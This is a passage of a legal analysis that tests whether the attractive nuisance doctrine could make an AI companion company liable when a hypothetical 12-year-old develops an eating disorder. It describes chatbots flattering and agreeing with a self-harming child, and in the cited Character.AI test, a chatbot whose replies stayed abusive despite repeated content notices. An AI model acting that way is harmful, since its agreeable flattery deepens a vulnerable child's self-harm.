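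Possession would then be easy to show, because the company that runs Nora's chatbot can change the character or close her account whenever it likes. Requiring literal possession of land would be absurd, because the only land involved is under a data center, which may belong to a cloud provider that knows nothing about Nora.

Nora has the stronger argument on trespass. If the company says she had no permission because she lied about her age, it concedes that she was a trespasser, which is what section 339 requires. If it says she had permission, she looks like an invitee, and it owed her ordinary care anyway. It can avoid this choice only by saying that she did not enter anything, which is the earlier argument about land.

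She also has the better argument on physical harm, since heart damage is a bodily injury even if it began with words on a screen. The company would do better to contest causation. Many children develop eating disorders without using a chatbot, and Nora might have become as ill without one. Techdirt's *Mother's Lawsuit Attempts To Hold Snapchat, Instagram Responsible For Her Daughter's Suicide* (2022) criticized the Rodriguez complaint for not showing how the companies were directly responsible for the death. Nora's lawyers would need to compare the chat records with her medical history to see whether she ate less after the character praised her for it.

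### Parts (a) and (b): what the company should have expected

Part (a) requires that the company knew, or had reason to know, that children were likely to get in. The estimate of 2 million minors is nearly enough to show this. Even without it, Nora's lawyers could cite public evidence about similar products, such as a report that one child allegedly began using Character.AI at nine (Michigan Public, 2024).

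The company would answer that it banned children and asked for birth dates, and that figures about other chatbots prove nothing about its own. That answer would be reasonable for a new service that children had never shown interest in, but weak for a company that used to admit teenagers and then excluded them, because many of those teenagers presumably want to come back. In either case, a company that knows children are ignoring its ban cannot use the ban to show that it did not expect them.

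Part (b) is harder, because Nora has to show that the company should have recognized an unreasonable risk of death or serious bodily harm. CHILD USA argues that reported incidents of chatbots harming children "establish foreseeability as a matter of law", meaning that a judge could decide the point without a jury. This claim is too strong, because many of the incidents are untested allegations about other companies' products, and the harm this company should have foreseen depends on how its own chatbot behaved and what its staff knew.

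Suppose the company's records suggest three serious injuries a year for every million minors who use the app, or six a year in all. The company would say that this risk is too small to worry about, but the Third Circuit thought that roughly one death for every four million lighters sold was enough to send BIC's case to a jury. The company would also say that it could not have predicted what a language model would say about food, but it did not have to predict the exact words. If it trained the character to be agreeable, it should have realized that the character might agree with a child who was harming herself.

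Nora probably wins on (b) if records like these exist. Without them, she would need an expert to testify that ordinary testing would have revealed the problem, and the company would have a fair chance of winning.

### Part (c): whether Nora misjudged the risk because of her age

The answer to (c) depends heavily on how the judge describes the risk. If the risk is going without food, the company has a strong defense, because a normal 12-year-old knows that people need to eat. Nora's lawyers would instead describe the risk as coming to trust a character that seems to care about her and approves of nearly everything she says, and that risk is not at all obvious.

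A case about a boy named Daniel and a fire would help them. Daniel knew the fire was there, and someone had once told him that fire was dangerous. Enjuris' *Attractive Nuisance Doctrine* quotes the court as saying that this did not "necessarily mean that he realized the risk" of going near it, and the landowner was liable for his injuries. Nora may similarly have known that the character was software, perhaps because a notice on the screen told her so, without understanding how its praise was affecting her.

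But (c) also requires that she misjudged the risk because of her youth, and the company has two good arguments against this. Dolores Garcia, who jumped onto the stack of panels, was also 12, and she lost on this point. The experiments on flattery and goodbyes found that adults are susceptible to these techniques too.

Nora's lawyers could compare her to Jerry Fitzsimmons, the 12-year-old who won his Kansas turntable case because the danger was unfamiliar. The comparison is limited because an adult would probably have seen what the turntable could do to a leg. Nora has the better argument that she didn't understand the danger, but (c) also requires that her youth be the reason, and on that point the company's argument is stronger. So (c) slightly favors the company until someone shows that children recognize these techniques less often than adults do. A jury that had read five months of a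 12-year-old's messages might well disagree.

### Part (d): when a worthwhile safeguard is not a "slight" burden

Under part (d), the usefulness of the condition to the possessor and the burden of removing the danger must be "slight as compared with the risk to children involved". Some invented figures show why this wording matters more than it seems to.

The app has 2 million minor users and causes three serious injuries a year per million. A safeguard costing $30 million a year, such as a much better age check with human reviewers, would reduce this to one per million. It would therefore prevent two injuries per million users, or four a year:

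2 million users × (3 − 1) injuries per million = 4 injuries

If each serious injury costs $12 million, counting medical care, lost earnings and suffering, the safeguard prevents $48 million of harm a year. It costs $30 million, so this is a fairly easy case in ordinary negligence. A jury could find that a reasonable company would have adopted the safeguard.

Under (d), the claim may fail on the same figures. The safeguard would cost $30 million and prevent $48 million in harm, and few people would call a cost of 62.5 percent of the harm prevented slight. Nora's lawyers could compare the cost with the whole risk, six injuries or $72 million, because (d) refers to the risk to children and not to the part of it that a safeguard removes. But $30 million is still more than 40 percent of $72 million, and this comparison overstates the safeguard's benefit, since two children a year would still get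 hurt.

If the safeguard instead cost $3 million, it would still prevent $48 million of harm, at about 6 percent of that amount, or $750,000 per injury prevented. That cost does look slight. The $30 million safeguard would look equally slight only if each injury cost $120 million.

Section 339 sets no percentage, so a court would have some freedom in weighing the burden. Nora's best response to the $30 million figure is the Restatement comment from the Ohio pool case about grave risks that a possessor could remove "without any serious interference" with the legitimate use of the land. If the company earns $1.5 billion a year, $30 million is 2 percent of its revenue and would hardly interfere with its business. The company would reply that (d) compares the burden with the risk, not with the possessor's wealth. That seems the more natural reading, although a sympathetic judge could use the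 comment to support Nora.

Product liability has no such weighting. California has a risk-benefit test for design defects, which SCOCAblog's *The Platform Is the Product* describes as a plain comparison of a design's benefits with its risks. A plaintiff who can show that a safer design was worth $48 million and cost $30 million has a good case under that test.

Part (d) favors the possessor because, the comment explains, the public has a strong interest in letting possessors use their own land freely, and the person asking for protection had no right to be there. Neither reason applies as strongly to a company that runs a business for millions of strangers. Part (d) also counts only the risk to children, so it leaves out a safeguard's benefit to vulnerable adults, which ordinary negligence would include.

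#### Adding the product's usefulness

So far, the calculation includes only the cost of the safeguard. Part (d) also weighs the usefulness of the condition, and some safeguards would make the product less useful. If the company made the character less affectionate for everyone and lost $20 million a year in profit because adults used it less, that loss would be part of the cost of protecting children.

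| Cost of safeguard | Profit lost from adults | Total | Share of $48 million in harm prevented | Worth taking in ordinary negligence? | "Slight" under (d)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | None | $30 million | 63% | Yes | Probably not |
| $3 million | None | $3 million | 6% | Yes | Probably |
| $3 million | $20 million | $23 million | 48% | Yes | Probably not |
| $30 million | $20 million | $50 million | 104% | No | No |

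In this example, lost usefulness turns a cheap safeguard into one that fails (d), and it makes the expensive one fail ordinary negligence too.

Lost profit is a crude measure of what adults would lose, because some of the product's value to them would not show up in the company's accounts. Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, notes that AI companions have hundreds of millions of users. Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, suggests that they may support people who cannot get mental health treatment and let them discuss sensitive subjects without being judged. Both scholars also describe serious dangers, so a jury need not conclude that the product does more good than harm.

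Part (d) refers to usefulness "to the possessor". Megan Garcia alleged that many of Character.AI's features were unnecessary for users and existed only to benefit the company. That accusation is powerful in a product liability case, but it would help the company under a literal reading of (d), because a feature that keeps people paying is useful to whoever collects the money. A judge could avoid this result by relying on the word "legitimate" in the Restatement comment. At the very least, a company that says it serves only adults should not be able to count the profit it makes from children toward usefulness.

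Nora's lawyers can strengthen their case by choosing carefully which safeguard to propose. Garcia's complaint listed several, including restricting the app to adults, charging everyone a subscription as a kind of age gate, adding parental controls and removing the humanlike features. Removing the humanlike features would burden adults the most. A subscription would burden them less, but it might not keep children out, since Sewell Setzer paid for one. A reliable age check fits Nora's case best because it would mostly affect people who were never supposed to be there, although some adults would leave rather than prove their age.

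The lawyers would also need real figures. Garcia alleged that safer designs would add little or nothing to production costs, but also that Character Technologies believed effective safety measures would be too expensive. Both could be true if the company was wrong about the cost, but a jury would want to see the accounts. On the figures here, the company wins (d) if the only effective safeguard costs $30 million, and Nora wins it if a $3 million age check would have worked and driven few adults away.

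### Part (e): reasonable care

The last part is the easiest for Nora. The company knew about 2 million minors and asked them for a birth date but never tried to check it. It did nothing when one user talked about skipping meals for months. Her lawyers could use other companies' practices to show what was possible, and they could cite the safeguards in California's SB 243. That law does not govern an Ohio company's conduct toward an Ohio child, but a jury could treat it as evidence of what careful companies do.

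The company would point to its ban, a notice that the characters are not real, and perhaps some parental controls. OpenAI introduced controls in September 2025, and CHILD USA notes that parents have to opt in to them. Such controls are useful when parents know about the account, but Nora's parents didn't, and a company that bans children can hardly expect parents to adjust the settings on an account it prohibits.

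A working content filter would be better evidence of care. Garcia's lawyers described a test in which someone claiming to be 13 talked to a Character.AI chatbot. The app displayed a notice about inappropriate content eight times, but the chatbot's replies remained abusive. If Nora's company had a similar filter, the notices would show that the company could detect a problem and kept the conversation going anyway.

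She would lose if she failed to prove (c) or (d), even if she proved (e), because section 339 requires all five parts. In ordinary negligence, by contrast, a jury weighs the same facts together, so very careless conduct could make up for uncertainty about what a 12-year-old understands.

### Changing one fact at a time

**The harm is purely emotional.** Nora becomes depressed and stops seeing her friends, but has no bodily injury. She now fails a threshold requirement, however careless the company was. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* gives a similar example, in which a companion isolates its user and causes depression or anxiety, to show that tort law offers fewer remedies for emotional harm. K.G.M.'s verdict against Meta and YouTube suggests that a negligence claim for such harm can succeed in California. Nora's lawyers might argue that weeks of poor sleep are physical harm, but (b) would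 require them to show that the company should have foreseen death or serious bodily harm, not just tiredness.

**Nora is 16.** Part (a) is easier to prove, because more 16-year-olds than 12-year-olds probably try to use a service like this. But (c) is much harder. She probably understands chatbots at least as well as her parents do, so her lawyers would have to show that teenagers are worse at resisting this kind of attachment even when they understand it. Section 339 does not obviously cover that, so Justice Levin's reasoning in the slingshot case would help more. The AI LEAD Act's presumption about warnings to minors would also help if Congress passed the Act. Part (d) might be harder too, because an age check has to be more intrusive to distinguish a 16-year-old from an adult than to recognize a 12-year-old.

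**Nora is an adult.** Section 339 no longer applies, however vulnerable she is. Ohio's exception for rescuers might cover a father injured while trying to help his 12-year-old daughter, but not a lonely 30-year-old. Nora would have to rely on negligence or product liability, and she would face the defense of assumption of risk, which is less useful against children. Stein (2022), in *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that this defense can completely bar a claim by someone who knowingly and voluntarily took on a danger. The requirement that she acted knowingly gives an adult some protection, because someone who chose to talk to a chatbot did not necessarily agree to let it encourage an illness.

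**The company invites Nora to use the app.** She is still 12, but the service welcomes children her age. In a similar recent case, Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple are suing Google over the version of Gemini, its AI model, on school-issued Chromebooks. In their product liability suit, they accuse Google of negligence and allege that Gemini led their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession". A child using a computer her school gave her is far from being a trespasser. If a court treated the software as premises, the daughter would be an invitee, and Google would owe her ordinary care even without section 339.

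### Whether the rule adds anything

That last variation leads to the most damaging objection to using attractive nuisance against chatbot companies. The rule only gives a trespassing child the ordinary care that an invited visitor already receives. Most young chatbot users have permission to use the product, so the rule would give them no extra protection and would require them to prove five conditions.

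The law in several states strengthens the objection. In Ohio, ordinary care toward an invited 12-year-old already means more care than an adult would get. California no longer has a separate attractive nuisance rule, and Megan Garcia got past a motion to dismiss in Florida without using one.

The objection is basically right for invited users. But the rule might still give a child like Nora an answer to the company's terms of use. In a state that keeps the visitor categories, the company could argue that it owed her almost nothing because she broke its rules, and attractive nuisance is a well-established reply to that argument.

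Families can also reply that minors can generally cancel their contracts. Garcia formally rejected any agreement that Sewell had made with Character Technologies. Canceling helps against a clause limiting the company's liability, but it could hurt families on the question of permission. If Nora's contract is canceled, the company can say that she never had any right to use the app, which makes her look even more like a trespasser. Attractive nuisance avoids this problem because it does not depend on a contract or permission.

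The gap may be small, because a company can claim a landowner's protection only if a court treats its service as land, and most judges probably won't. If they don't, Nora can argue, like the boy on the Chicago lumber pile, that she did not trespass against this defendant and does not need an exception. Her lawyers should therefore keep attractive nuisance in reserve. If the company argues like a landowner, they should insist that it also accept the landowner's duty to children. They should be ready to do this because the court in the Maine trailer case gave the trailer's owner the protection without the duty.

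The rule might also give courts a precedent for expecting children to misjudge danger. A chatbot company will often argue that the child made her own choices, kept coming back, and ignored a notice that the character was not real. Judges in attractive nuisance cases have heard similar arguments since the 1870s. When the Supreme Court of Ohio adopted the rule, it observed that children "still do not always appreciate danger" and that the common law has to adapt to protect them in a changing world. Such precedent would be useful to a judge who has few appellate decisions about chatbots to follow.

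Much the same idea appears in the slingshot case and in Ohio's general rule about care for children. But the attractive nuisance cases describe in unusual detail how children behave around particular dangers, and they involve defendants who had told children to stay away.

Citing these cases is risky because a judge persuaded by the comparison might adopt the rule's limits along with its principle, and require physical harm, a mistake due to youth and a slight burden. If the safeguard would cost $30 million, Nora could win an ordinary negligence claim but lose under (d) on the same facts. Her lawyers should therefore cite the old cases to show that the company should have expected children and their mistakes. They should also argue that the limits in section 339 protect a landowner's freedom to use land, which a chatbot company is not exercising.
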